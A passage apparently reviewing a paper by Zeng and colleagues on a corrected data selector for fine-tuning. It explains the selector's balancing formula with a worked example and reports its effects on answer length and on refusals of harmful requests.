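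The paper does not report how much the behaviour scores vary between runs, so small differences between them may be chance. It also combines the scores into a single index of drift, which is hard to interpret. According to the index's formula, a value below 1 would mean that the changes were smaller than the normal variation between runs, but Zeng and colleagues treat the largest value in their results table, 0.42, as a substantial change.

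Their corrected selector starts from any existing score $s(x)$ and penalises a selection whose mix of answer styles differs from the pool's. It adds one example at a time, choosing the highest value of

$$s(x)+\lambda\,\Delta c(x)-2\rho\,\bigl(\hat\mu_S-\hat\mu_P\bigr)\cdot\phi(x).$$

Here $\Delta c(x)$ is the new topic coverage the example would add, $\phi(x)$ lists its features, such as whether it is long or contains a refusal, and $\hat\mu_S$ and $\hat\mu_P$ are the averages of those features in the selection so far and in the pool. The constants $\lambda$ and $\rho$ weight coverage and balance. Suppose 20% of the pool's answers are long, but 34% of the selected ones are. With $\rho=1$, the next long answer loses 0.28 points and the next short one gains 0.28, so a long answer must score more than 0.56 points higher on the other terms to be chosen over a short one.

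The correction, when applied to the quality score, kept nearly all of the improvement in task performance and brought the other behaviours close to those of the model trained on randomly selected data. Balancing topics alone reduced the increase in answer length only from 12.3% to 10.8%, while balancing everything reduced it to 3.1%.

The correction removes desirable changes along with undesirable ones. Quality selection had raised refusals of harmful requests from 81.2% to 85.1%, and the corrected selector brought them back to 81.9%. The corrected selector is designed to keep the pool's mix of behaviours, so a developer who wants a safer model would need to set a different target, with more refusals of harmful requests and fewer of harmless ones.
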